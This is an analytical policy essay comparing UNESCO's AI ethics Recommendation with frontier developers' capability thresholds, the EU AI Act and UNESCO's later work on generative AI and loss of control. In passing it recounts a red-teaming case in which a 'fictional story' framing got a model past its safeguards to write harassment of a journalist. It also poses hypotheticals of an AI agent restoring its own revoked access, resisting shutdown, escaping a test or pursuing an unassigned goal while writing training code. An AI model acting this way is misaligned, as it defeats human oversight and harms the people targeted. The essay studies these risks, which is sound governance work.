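OpenAI's framework leaves out most of the harms that UNESCO's drafters had in mind. It tracks a risk only if the risk is new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021, and the harm is immediate or irreparable. Biased hiring would probably fail both tests, since employers discriminated long before 2021 and a rejected applicant can win compensation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm.

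Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, consider this kind of list too narrow. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only capabilities that someone could misuse, but they broadened it after workshops with people from companies, government, universities and civil society. They argue that focusing on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities can distract from current hazards and lets companies avoid accountability for slow damage to society. Their eight categories therefore include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A model would cross the discrimination threshold if its bias scores were worse than acceptable industry standards and it produced substantially different outcomes for different groups. It would cross the economic threshold if it could displace so many workers, without remedies such as a basic income, that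 large groups lost all means of subsistence.

This proposal is closer in spirit to the Recommendation, and it would give paragraph 29, on bias, some of the figures it lacks. Raman and colleagues suggest that auditors compare outcome rates between groups, and that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. But the proposal is harder for developers to apply than a cyber threshold. Testers can find out before a model is sold whether it can break into a server, but whether it will impoverish a region depends on employers and on tax and welfare policy, which the developer does not control. Discrimination falls between these cases, because developers can measure bias early but unequal outcomes appear only once someone uses the model to make decisions about people. The phrase "acceptable industry standards" also lets the industry set much of the standard for its own conduct.

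Raman and colleagues accept part of this difficulty, since they want some thresholds to trigger only stronger risk management or limits on particular uses, not a halt. That seems right. International standards could cover both kinds of harm, provided they did not treat a biased credit model as the same sort of emergency as a bioweapons assistant.

### When a model crosses its cyber threshold

Other developers will probably face the decision OpenAI faced with Astra. Anthropic, for example, said Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

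Suppose a company plans to release a general-purpose model in three weeks. In the last round of tests, the model uses flaws nobody knew about to break into copies of several well-protected hospital and power networks, without help from the testers. The model has crossed the company's highest cyber threshold.

| Question | UNESCO's Recommendation | A policy like OpenAI's of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the company recognise the danger? | It assesses risks wherever harm is possible (25), without a set test or level | It compares test results with written levels |
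| Can development continue? | Yes, if measures prevent the harm (25, 27) | Only once the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
| Can the company release the model? | After broad testing if human rights are at risk (51) | If the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Who may use it? | Benefits should be accessible to all (28), and states should help prevent malicious use (55) | Possibly only users whom the company trusts |
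| Who decides? | Governments and multilateral organisations should lead on safety (64) | The company's management, under a board committee |
| What does the company disclose? | Appropriate information, possibly including code or datasets (38, 39) | Test results and reasoning, with redactions where necessary |

Only the threshold policy gives the engineers a usable instruction. They must stop or add safeguards, and they know which finding triggered the change. Under the Recommendation, managers could cancel the model, delay it or offer it to selected hospitals, and defend any of these choices as proportionate. Releasing it with only a warning would be hard to defend, because under paragraph 25 the measures should "preclude" the harm.

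The Recommendation covers smaller harms better than OpenAI's framework does. An attack that closed one hospital for a day would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but paragraph 25 of the Recommendation applies to "any harm to human beings". The Recommendation also has no exception for competition, whereas OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI can do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company announces it, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but the least careful company could still influence how well the others protect the public.

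Management can enforce the company policy by ordering its engineers to stop, while UNESCO cannot give anyone orders. But the policy gives outsiders no power to hold management to it, and the company can rewrite it. A government acting on paragraph 64 could fill this gap by making an agreed level a legal requirement.

### Publishing and withholding

The company in the example would also have to decide what to publish. Under paragraph 39, transparency may require "the sharing of code or datasets" where there are serious threats to human rights. A model that can disable hospitals is surely such a threat, since it endangers lives. Yet if the company published the code of the attacks, anyone could repeat them. Under paragraph 38, transparency may need to be balanced against other principles, including safety and security, but the paragraph does not specify which should prevail.

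Openness usually makes the hiring program safer, because outside researchers who can study the data may find a bias that the supplier missed. But openness about a tool for attacking computers helps attackers as well as defenders, and the attackers may act before the defenders finish their repairs.

Under paragraph 39, transparency aims to give appropriate information to "the respective addressees", so sharing a dataset need not mean publishing it. The company could show its full results to a government agency and to the makers of the flawed software, and give the public only the conclusions. OpenAI did something similar with the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found, which it began to disclose to the people who maintain the software. A full public notice would have told criminals about the flaws before the maintainers could repair them.

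Neither paragraph mentions a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Weights now matter more for misuse than code or data, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Raman and colleagues point out that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall released weights. They therefore recommend a wider margin of safety for open models, such as a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. A company that is unsure whether to release dangerous material also has good reason to withhold it, since it can publish later but cannot undo a release.

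Restrictions can also harm legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. If hospitals in poorer countries could not get the version for defenders, the restrictions would also conflict with the aim of access for all in paragraph 28.

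A company may also use safety as a pretext for secrecy. OpenAI's framework permits redactions to protect intellectual property as well as safety. Paragraph 38 of UNESCO's Recommendation gives privacy, safety and security as examples of principles that can limit transparency, and commercial interest does not obviously belong with them. The public cannot tell from a redacted page which reason applied. Paragraph 51 offers a partial remedy. It recommends that states introduce enforceable transparency protocols that cover privately held information of public interest. A state could then let an inspector read the full results without making them public.

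## Can a framework built around uses of AI govern general-purpose models?

Much of UNESCO's Recommendation depends on knowing what an AI system is for. The supplier of a hiring program could easily say, but the developer of a frontier model could not, because its customers will use the model in law, medicine, programming and many other fields, including some the developer has never considered.

### Judging a system by its purpose

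Under paragraph 26 of UNESCO's Recommendation, people who choose to use AI should be able to justify their choice, and the method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights and suit the context. Paragraph 56 encourages states to consider certifying AI systems using criteria that include "the sensitivity of the application domain". Under paragraph 70, transparency rules should take account of a system's intended use and target audience. Even the two practices that paragraph 26 rules out, social scoring and mass surveillance, are uses of AI rather than types of it.

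This approach has considerable advantages. The same model may be harmless when it drafts a birthday message and dangerous when it advises a judge on a prison sentence, and a rule based only on the model would treat both uses alike. Rules about uses also tend to remain applicable as technology changes. An employer that replaces its old scoring program with a frontier model still has to justify how it selects applicants under paragraph 26, which needs no amendment to cover the new model.

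The justification has to start from an aim, which makes it hard to apply to general-purpose models. An employer can state its aim (finding qualified staff), compare the hiring program with alternatives such as trained interviewers, and ask whether the gain is worth the risk to applicants. A frontier developer aims to build a model that is good at almost everything, and hardly any ability is excessive for an aim that broad.

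Paragraph 25 might offer a way around this. None of the processes in a system's life cycle "shall exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims", and training is one of those processes. A company that only wants to sell a writing assistant therefore arguably should not train it to break into computer networks. This is a good argument against unnecessary abilities in a narrow product, but it is weaker for a general-purpose model, because the developer can describe its aim as broadly as it likes and hacking skill has legitimate uses too.

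A defender of the Recommendation could instead apply paragraph 26 to the companies that build products on the model, since each chooses a use and could justify it. This works for harms that arise from a particular use, such as biased hiring. It works much less well for a danger in the model itself, because each company would have to search for the same hidden weakness, and most would lack the expertise or access to find it. It also fails to cover criminals, who choose a use too but will not carry out an assessment.

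In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) raises a related objection to regulation that sorts AI by risk. These regulators define a risk, measure it and concentrate on the worst cases. In European meat safety, one of Fry's examples, they can measure the risk by checking for bacteria such as salmonella. Fry argues that for certain AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or extent of harm, so "deep uncertainty" is a more accurate term than "risk". General-purpose models make the calculation even harder, because an assessor who does not know how a model will be used has to guess both figures.

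### Before release, or without it

The strongest evidence that the Recommendation covers more than uses of AI is paragraph 2(b), which counts research, design and development as parts of a system's life cycle. No provision exempts a model because it is not yet in use. Paragraph 27 also treats the training of models as part of making AI safe, so it is rather a technicality to object that the text is about AI systems and that no product containing the model exists when training begins. A government could fairly cite both paragraphs in support of rules on training.

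Paragraph 51 goes further and calls for broad testing before AI actors release a system on the market. This instruction has two weaknesses for frontier models. First, it applies only to systems already identified as potential risks to human rights, but developers often need the tests to find out that a model is dangerous. They can reasonably solve this by reading the paragraph as treating every frontier model as a potential risk. The second weakness is harder to resolve through interpretation, because the deadline for testing is the market release, and a company may use a model for months before releasing it or never release it at all.

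Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary revised in May 2026, gives several examples of companies using models internally before release. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Anthropic's staff worked with versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it, and more of them did so over time. In that case there was no clear point at which development ended and use began, so even a rule that required testing "before use" would need to define that phrase more exactly.

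Companies can use such models in their legal or personnel departments, but Pistillo is more concerned about their use in designing, training or improving later models, because AI systems that help build their successors could speed up progress so much that people would no longer understand or control the results. Pistillo adds that nobody can yet automate the whole process. Partial automation could still cause problems. Suppose a developer's unreleased model writes part of the code for training the next one and makes a subtle error, or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. The flaw could pass into the second model before anyone outside the company had seen the first. The company would not yet have missed the deadline in paragraph 51, because it would not have released either model.

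Paragraph 52 does apply during this period, since businesses should monitor every phase of the life cycle. But it puts special emphasis on public services and on systems that deal directly with end-users, and a model that only its developer's engineers can use is almost the opposite of these. The Recommendation would permit a government to control internal use but give it little guidance on how to do so.

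### UNESCO's paper on foundation models

UNESCO responded to the new models quite quickly, announcing a policy paper on foundation models on 9 June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. According to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the paper applies the Recommendation to these models and suggests a procedure for reducing their risks across the life cycle of a project.

ArtDependence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reprints the announcement at greater length. The procedure covers the design, development, deployment and purchase of AI systems. It includes advance assessments and ways to mitigate and redress harm, and UNESCO refers governments to the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment for help. The announcement lists malicious use, the amplification of existing biases, and disinformation as concerns behind the paper. Its only statistic is a 26-fold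 increase since 2012 in incidents of misuse such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), from AIAAIC, which collects reports of AI incidents.

UNESCO mentions more severe dangers only as background. It cites the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, and explains that the signatories feared a future in which artificial general intelligence becomes a reality. But it describes its own paper as covering the models' "known effects", and the announcement does not mention catastrophic risk. A focus on known effects suits bias and deepfakes, which were already observable in 2023, but not harms so severe that they must be prevented before they first occur.

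The paper also suggests steps for a model's developer. According to The Decoder's *UNESCO publishes policy paper on AI foundation models*, UNESCO suggests that OpenAI could disclose all the data it used to train GPT-4 and make sure that ChatGPT gives references for its factual claims. These measures concern the model itself, whatever its users do with it, so UNESCO was able to look beyond individual uses. They would help researchers trace bias and readers check facts, but they wouldn't reveal how well GPT-4 could hack or whether it would follow an instruction to stop.

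Four months later, Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for the social and human sciences, presented the paper and the impact assessment at a workshop on generative AI. IGF's *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023) records that the moderator, Yves Poullet, pointed out that companies do not develop foundation models for specific purposes. Yet one of the workshop's conclusions was that regulation already concentrates on the development and sale of generative AI, and that end users should be more accountable. This is a useful corrective because users can choose to do harm, for example by making a deepfake of a colleague, and even the best rules for model developers would not remove the need for rules about what users do.

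At the same workshop, Omor Faruque, a 17-year-old from Bangladesh, suggested a public registry of foundation models with their owners, purposes and potential risks. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper from the United Nations University, also called for international governance with a particular focus on foundation models.

### The impact assessment applied to a frontier model

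UNESCO originally intended the ethical impact assessment for "AI system developers", according to a flyer it issued before the tool existed. The published version is mainly for buyers of AI systems, but UNESCO says developers can use it too. UNESCO has also tested the assessment with public and private institutions in Latin America, according to Apolitical.

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, already uses it internally and plans to sell it. The table compares the answers its staff would probably give on the form with those for a hiring program.

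| Question on the form | Hiring program | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| In what sector and for what business function? | Human resource management | "General purpose", a box on the form for both |
| Does it rely on an off-the-shelf model? | Perhaps, and the buyer lists the risks that come with it | No, other companies will build on this one |
| Did the team consider doing without AI? | Yes, it considered trained interviewers | Impossible to answer without a particular task |
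| Could the impacts be irreversible, or involve life and death? | Rarely | Yes, in some uses |
| Has the team tested the system before use? | Yes, on applicants from different groups | Partly, but staff began to use it during testing |
| Can a person override its decisions? | Yes, a named manager can | It depends on the customer and on how the model acts |
| Could it make decisions that the people in charge lack the expertise to override? | Unlikely | Quite possibly, for example in advanced programming |
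| Which extreme cases would warrant stopping it immediately? | Systematic rejection of one group | The company writes its own list |

Some of these questions are better than anything in the Recommendation itself. The one about expertise identifies a weakness of human oversight, since a supervisor who cannot follow what a system is doing can hardly correct it. The last question would make a company think about stopping before an emergency. Another is whether the model acquires abilities from data it processes in use. UNESCO also encourages teams to brainstorm about extreme and unlikely scenarios. A conscientious developer could learn something from completing the form.

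The rating of harms is less suitable. Teams rate the gravity of each possible harm, and the highest level, "catastrophic", covers the worst dangers but does not single them out. It includes catastrophic harm to democratic society, the loss of welfare of entire communities, and harm that deprives only some of the affected people of their right to life. A hospital program that caused one patient's death would therefore probably get the same rating as a model that helped to start a pandemic. The difference would appear only in a separate entry, which records how many people a harm affects and whether it extends to future generations.

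Teams also have to rate the likelihood of each harm as low, medium, high or very high, with no option for "unknown". If a developer has no evidence about whether its model would ever resist a shutdown, "low" is the tempting choice, but UNESCO defines "low" as improbable, and the developer does not know that resistance is improbable. A box for deep uncertainty, in Fry's sense, would let teams answer more honestly.

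No rating on the form requires a particular action. A company could rate a harm as catastrophic and likely, describe some safeguards and still release the model, whereas a capability threshold comes with an action decided in advance. According to the form's guidance, severity depends partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams", and here the team works for the company that wants to sell the model.

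The form may have more influence when buyers use it. A ministry that wants a chatbot built on a frontier model can send the difficult questions to the companies competing for the contract, and UNESCO recommends using the answers to help choose between them. If enough governments insisted on good answers about testing and stopping, suppliers would have a commercial reason to get them from the model's developer. This gives even a country without an AI industry some influence, but not over models that developers keep for their own use.

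### How the European Union dealt with the problem

The EU's AI Act also sorts AI largely by use. As Fry explains, it bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Unlike a hiring program, a frontier model does not fit neatly into this scheme, so the EU gave providers of general-purpose models separate duties that apply however customers use the models.

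The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two thresholds for the computation used in training, measured in floating point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and classifies it as having systemic risk. Systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, so the EU could address both UNESCO's concerns and catastrophic risks.

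A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model is less capable than the amount of training suggests, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel.

The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

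- It evaluates the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It assesses and mitigates systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model.
- It reports serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It protects the model and the computers that hold it against theft and other attacks.

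According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, the risks to assess include potential loss of control over the model. Pistillo notes that the accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The Recommendation covers loss of control only by inference and does not mention automating AI research.

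The EU is also clearer about who is responsible when one company adapts another's model. Paragraph 42 of the Recommendation ties responsibility to each actor's role in the life cycle, which is fair but vague. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The duties therefore stay with the developer of a frontier model and don't apply to most businesses that build on it.

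The amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. A developer with better methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold, and a model above it might have no dangerous abilities. The Commission's powers to designate models, hear objections and adjust the threshold should correct some of these errors. Capability thresholds measure danger more directly, but they require a model to test. The great advantage of counting operations is that a company can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody knows how the model will be used.

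These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. During the first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with companies that had signed the Code and promised not to treat incomplete compliance as a breach of it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including through fines. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission expects companies that follow the Code to submit their safety frameworks and a report on each model, so officials have documents to check.

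Internal use remains a problem even for the EU. Küsters' doubt about whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach is part of a wider dispute about whether the Act applies to internal deployment, which Pistillo calls "an open question". The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models that serve only scientific research. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

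A model that helps build the next commercial model might well meet the first condition, since the company could hardly sell the second model without the first. But a developer could reply that this is the kind of research the Act excludes. The guidelines do not settle this, because they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, Pistillo reports. A government that wanted to turn paragraph 2(b) of the Recommendation into law could start with a similar duty and also require developers to test a model before their own staff begin to rely on it.

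## What has UNESCO said and done about generative AI and frontier risk?

Since its 2023 paper on foundation models, UNESCO has worked on generative AI mainly in fields it already knew well, such as education, gender equality and advice to lawmakers. Most of this work concerns harms that ordinary users can see in a model's answers. In September 2026, UNESCO's leaders also spoke about AI getting out of control, but the ministerial statement UNESCO issued with Saudi Arabia that month does not mention this danger.

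### Schools and stereotypes

UNESCO held a ministerial round table on generative AI in May 2023 and published guidance for schools and universities later that year. By then, hundreds of millions of people were using tools such as ChatGPT, but very few countries had policies to make that use safe and ethical, according to UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools*. UNESCO's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* assesses possible harm to human agency, inclusion, equity, gender equality, and the diversity of languages, cultures and opinions. UNESCO was also concerned that most countries' laws did not protect users' data and that schools were largely unprepared to check the tools.

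UNESCO's guidance contains seven steps for governments, including adopting data protection standards, according to GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education. UNESCO also recommended teacher training and a minimum age of 13 for using AI tools in the classroom. An inspector could easily check whether a school follows the age limit, but the limit only protects children from the tool and does nothing for people an adult user sets out to harm.

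UNESCO's 2024 study *Challenging systematic prejudices* tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. It examined which words the models associated with women and men, whether they described people of each gender positively or negatively, and how much the generated texts varied by gender and culture. The study found "unequivocal evidence of prejudice" against women in every model, according to NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO*.

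GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result for that model was of limited relevance even then. The approach is more interesting, because the researchers examined models that companies can build into many products, and a prejudice in such a model may affect all of them. UNESCO was therefore able to study a general-purpose model without knowing how it would be used. But the tests measure how a model writes about people, not what else it can do. A model that passed all three might still be able to break into a hospital's network.

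### Red teaming for everyone

Red teaming means looking for an AI system's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. Large AI companies usually do this in private. In *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) describe a version that schools, charities and public bodies can run themselves. They work for Humane Intelligence, which had run such an exercise with UNESCO where senior diplomats and UNESCO staff tested models for bias against women.

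The organisers first choose a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot judges girls and boys differently in science. Specialists in the subject write prompts with blanks. Participants fill in the blanks and then change a woman's name to a man's to see whether the answer changes. Reviewers check the answers that participants flagged as harmful, remove any flagged by mistake and send the results to the model's developer. Six months or a year later, the organisers ask what the developer has done in response.

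In one example, a teacher asks for an assessment of a maths student who hands in homework on time, scores between B and A+, and never raises a hand in class. The model wrote that a student named David had the potential to excel, but that one named Chineme could grow further if she had opportunities to build her confidence. Chowdhury and colleagues see a potential bias, since her success appears to depend on support and his does not. This is weak evidence, because Chineme is a Nigerian name, so the difference may have more to do with ethnicity than with gender, and because a model can word its answer differently each time. The playbook includes a warning against condemning a whole system because of one biased answer.

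In another exercise, on deliberate misuse, a participant asked a model for a story about a journalist named Maria, with ten insults about her work translated into French and German. The participant added that the story was fictional, so the model did not need to apply its safeguards. The model supplied material that a harasser could spread through fake accounts. In a UNESCO survey of 901 women journalists in 125 countries, 73% said they had experienced online violence.

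Someone who wants help with a cyberattack might try the same trick, so the method is relevant to dangerous capabilities even though the playbook does not cover them. Chowdhury and colleagues accept that companies sometimes need to test in private for security reasons, but object that the developers then define the tests and check the results themselves. This objection applies well beyond gender bias, since OpenAI and Anthropic have much the same freedom with their capability thresholds.

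The playbook would still need major changes before anyone used it for severe risks. Its participants need no technical skills, which is fine for insults because anyone can recognise one, but a layperson cannot tell whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Chowdhury and colleagues also recommend publicising the results on websites and social media, which would be reckless if a result were a working method of attack. The playbook sets no score at which a developer must change or withdraw a model. In UNESCO's own exercise, Humane Intelligence did not reveal which model the participants had tested, so the public could not put pressure on its developer.

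UNESCO has also presented red teaming to regulators. In the podcast episode *Red teaming as a supervisory tool*, Chowdhury discusses how supervisory authorities can use it to find a system's weaknesses and ways it could be misused, even with limited resources. Regulators are a promising audience because, unlike a charity, they may have the legal power to demand access or order changes. But limited resources would be a serious obstacle with a frontier model, since OpenAI needed expert-led assessments to determine the extent of Astra's capabilities.

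### Advice for lawmakers

In August 2024, UNESCO published a consultation paper by Gutiérrez (2024), a professor at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, for members of parliament. He sorted the world's AI laws and bills into nine approaches, ordered roughly from the lightest to the most demanding. The lightest laws only state principles. Others rely on technical standards, require companies to disclose information, or let them test products under supervision with looser rules. The most demanding laws impose duties according to risk, protect individual rights, or assign liability and penalties.

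Gutiérrez gives the Recommendation as an example of an instrument that promotes principles, but he explains that a law consisting only of principles creates no specific obligations and has no consequences for anyone who ignores it. Principles can still be included in stronger laws. He finds UNESCO's principles in Peru's 2023 AI law and in several bills. A bill in Argentina would let an authority stop the development of an AI system that violates the bill's principles. The Recommendation gives nobody this power, and a government would need something like it to enforce a capability threshold.

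UNESCO received more than 100 submissions from 36 countries and territories. *Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026) then presented a shorter, revised version, which UNESCO published before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. Both versions carry a notice that the opinions are not necessarily UNESCO's.

| Subject | Draft, 2024 | Final version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | The state delegates some or all of its regulatory power to standards bodies | Standards add detail to mandatory rules |
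| Rights | Rules protect people's rights and freedoms | Rules also create new rights, based on binding human rights treaties |
| Reasons to regulate | A separate discussion, which includes "unacceptable risk" | No separate discussion |
| Risk levels in the EU's AI Act | Unacceptable, high, systemic, limited, minimal | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal |
| Problems for lawmakers to consider | Eleven, including lethal autonomous weapons and environmental impact | Nine, without these two |

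The omission of "systemic" is the most important change for frontier models, because "systemic" is the EU's category for the most capable general-purpose models. A member of parliament who relied on the final version could conclude that the EU regulates AI only by use. The draft did not explain the category either, but a reader could have looked it up. The discussion of reasons to regulate, which was also cut, would have been useful because "unacceptable risk" is a natural heading for catastrophic harm. These cuts may have no policy significance, since Gutiérrez had to shorten the whole paper.

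In the final version, Gutiérrez adds a description of a South Korean law that requires certain AI businesses to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to run a risk management system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents. This law would be a better model for frontier legislation than most of the other examples. Gutiérrez also recommends flexible rules and supervised trials, particularly where risks are low and human rights are not at stake, which is a sensible limit.

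In both versions, Gutiérrez advises lawmakers to identify specific problems and legislate based on evidence. He warns that broad and lax rules can create a false sense of security. This is good advice for biased hiring, where researchers can study thousands of past decisions. For catastrophic risk, lawmakers cannot wait for a record of past cases, so they would have to accept other kinds of evidence, such as capability tests and near misses.

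### India's AI Safety Institute

UNESCO released its readiness assessment of India in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, after consulting more than 600 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. According to Hindustan Times' *UNESCO report urges India to review AI risks, environmental impact*, it recommended that India's AI Safety Institute map existing and emerging risks across all sectors and draw up a shared classification of harms. An incident repository, which collects reports of cases where AI failed or caused harm, could support this work. UNESCO also proposed examining whether laws such as the Information Technology Act are sufficient for the new risks.

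These proposals do better on the second test than paragraph 55 of the Recommendation, under which states should strengthen their institutions against malicious uses. The proposals specify which body should act and what it should produce, so anyone could check in a year whether the classification exists.

How much they help with frontier risk will depend on the institute's categories. Suppose an Indian bank reports that an AI agent restored its own access after staff had revoked it. If the categories include systems that resist control, analysts can collect such reports and notice a pattern. If the categories cover only bias, privacy and fraud, analysts may file the case as a technical fault. The recommendations that Hindustan Times describes leave the choice of categories to the institute.

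An incident repository is also limited to recording what has already gone wrong. Near misses can still reveal a catastrophic risk in time, if companies report them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach within a few days of discovering it, but Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it. A company whose agent misbehaved entirely on its own servers would find it much easier to keep quiet.

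India's government is free to ignore the assessment. S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, called it a "report card" and said the government's AI programme was flexible enough to accommodate corrections, but he did not promise to make them. By contrast, his ministry had recently issued a binding rule that required social media companies to remove unlawful material within three hours instead of 36.

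The readiness assessment could still become a useful way to raise frontier risk with governments. By September 2026, 78 countries had completed the assessment or were working on it, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. If UNESCO added questions about frontier models, such as who would respond if an AI agent attacked the country's hospitals, it could raise the subject with dozens of governments that have no domestic AI industry. Many of them presumably have no AI safety institute, so UNESCO would have to suggest another body to do the work.

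### What UNESCO's leaders mean by control

At UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh, Deputy Director-General Åsa Regnér said on 14 September that there were growing warnings about a possible loss of control over the *development* of AI. Control over development is lost when the technology advances faster than anyone can supervise it. The UN Scientific Panel defines a slightly different danger, the loss of control over individual systems. Poor supervision makes that more likely, but an agent could still escape from a test even if a government supervised every AI company in the country.

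Regnér referred to an earlier warning from the Panel and cited its finding that the benefits of AI are concentrated in a few countries and companies. She also said that company representatives had called development too fast and oversight too weak the previous week. At the opening ceremony the next day, she said that governance "struggles to keep pace", according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

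She answered that humans must stay in control, people must know who is responsible, and everyone should have a part in the crucial decisions. This is essentially the Recommendation's oversight principle, and like that principle, it includes no means of interrupting a system. Regnér admitted that it was difficult to take the risks seriously without letting fear of them block the opportunities.

Director-General Khaled El-Enany used stronger language in an interview with the news agency AFP in the same month. Arab News quotes him as saying there is "a risk" that AI "will get out of control if we don't intervene". He did not say whether he meant individual systems or the technology as a whole. The only intervention he described was to govern AI in an "ethical, inclusive, and fair way", which could have come from the Recommendation.

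El-Enany also offered UNESCO as a "true moderator" in the global debate. The offer is realistic because UNESCO has already brought 193 states to agree on one text and can speak to groups that rarely attend technical meetings about AI. He called Pope Leo XIV, who was about to visit UNESCO's headquarters, an "indispensable partner". In May, the pope had called for humanity to "disarm" AI so that it could not dominate people. A moderator may help governments agree that a danger exists, but someone else still has to test the models and order a company to stop.

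Tee Wee Ang, who works on the ethics of science and technology at UNESCO, was less alarmed. In an interview shortly before the forum, he said he would be "cautious about concluding that policymakers have already lost control", Arab News reports. He was referring to governments' ability to regulate AI in time, so his remark does not contradict a warning about autonomous agents.

Ang defended the Recommendation's voluntary status, arguing that it makes the framework flexible enough for governments to adjust as the technology develops. AI was only starting to reach the market on a large scale when member states were preparing to adopt the text. He left it to member states to decide whether they are ready for a treaty.

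This is a good argument for the choice states made in 2021, but a weaker one for relying on voluntary rules now. Binding rules can be easy to change too, like the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. Flexibility is also worth less when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a government may not get a second chance to strengthen weak rules.

Ang also said that the objective of governance "is not to slow innovation". This is a reasonable general aim, and he is right that people are more likely to adopt technology they trust. But a capability threshold sometimes requires a company to halt development, so anyone who supports thresholds has to accept that governance will occasionally slow innovation. El-Enany seemed more open to slowing innovation, since he described the "break" and dialogue of the previous weeks as very positive.

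Arab News also attributes to Ang the claim that many AI specialists privately think the technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The attribution is probably a mistake. The sentence directly follows a passage on Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and it fits his views far better than Ang's. Without confirmation from the recording, the claim is not reliable evidence of a UNESCO official's opinion.

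### The Riyadh statement

During the forum, ministers and senior officials from 60 countries held a closed meeting, which Regnér co-chaired for UNESCO. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, a Saudi research centre on AI ethics under UNESCO's auspices, then issued a joint statement. The Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026) printed the text.

The participants reaffirmed the Recommendation as a common framework for ethical, safe, inclusive and sustainable AI. They praised the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment, and encouraged UNESCO to help more countries use these tools to write national strategies. They also wanted to narrow the gaps in access to AI and its infrastructure, especially for Africa, and to protect children online. Their statement says governments and others should address "potential risks" in a way that preserves human rights and dignity, but it does not mention frontier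 models, dangerous capabilities, loss of control or catastrophe.

A generous reader could include all of these under "potential risks", or under the cross-border challenges on which the participants wanted closer cooperation. The statement would then pass the first test through a general term, as much of the Recommendation does. It fails the second because it does not identify anyone who should act on a dangerous model. UNESCO helped issue this text in the same week that its deputy head warned journalists about loss of control.

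The omission is understandable. Regnér pointed out that a rich country's needs differ from those of a country facing conflict, hunger or illiteracy, and a minister from the latter may care more about getting access to AI than about models that only a few foreign companies can build. A text for 60 countries also tends to be limited to points nobody objects to. But human control is hardly divisive, since 22 countries endorsed it in a declaration of their own that month. The text could have included a sentence supporting it without weakening the passages on access.

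Ang had said beforehand that he wanted participants to leave with stronger partnerships, a better understanding of practical problems and more capacity to apply ethical AI at home, and that people should not judge the forum by the number of its declarations. The forum achieved more on those goals than in declarations. According to Sabq's *الرياض تختتم منتدى اليونسكو لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي بمشاركة 60 وزيراً* (2026), a Saudi news report, ICAIRE celebrated the first 217 graduates of a course in applied AI ethics, who came from 41 countries and territories, and announced a programme to train 10,000 public-sector leaders over two years.

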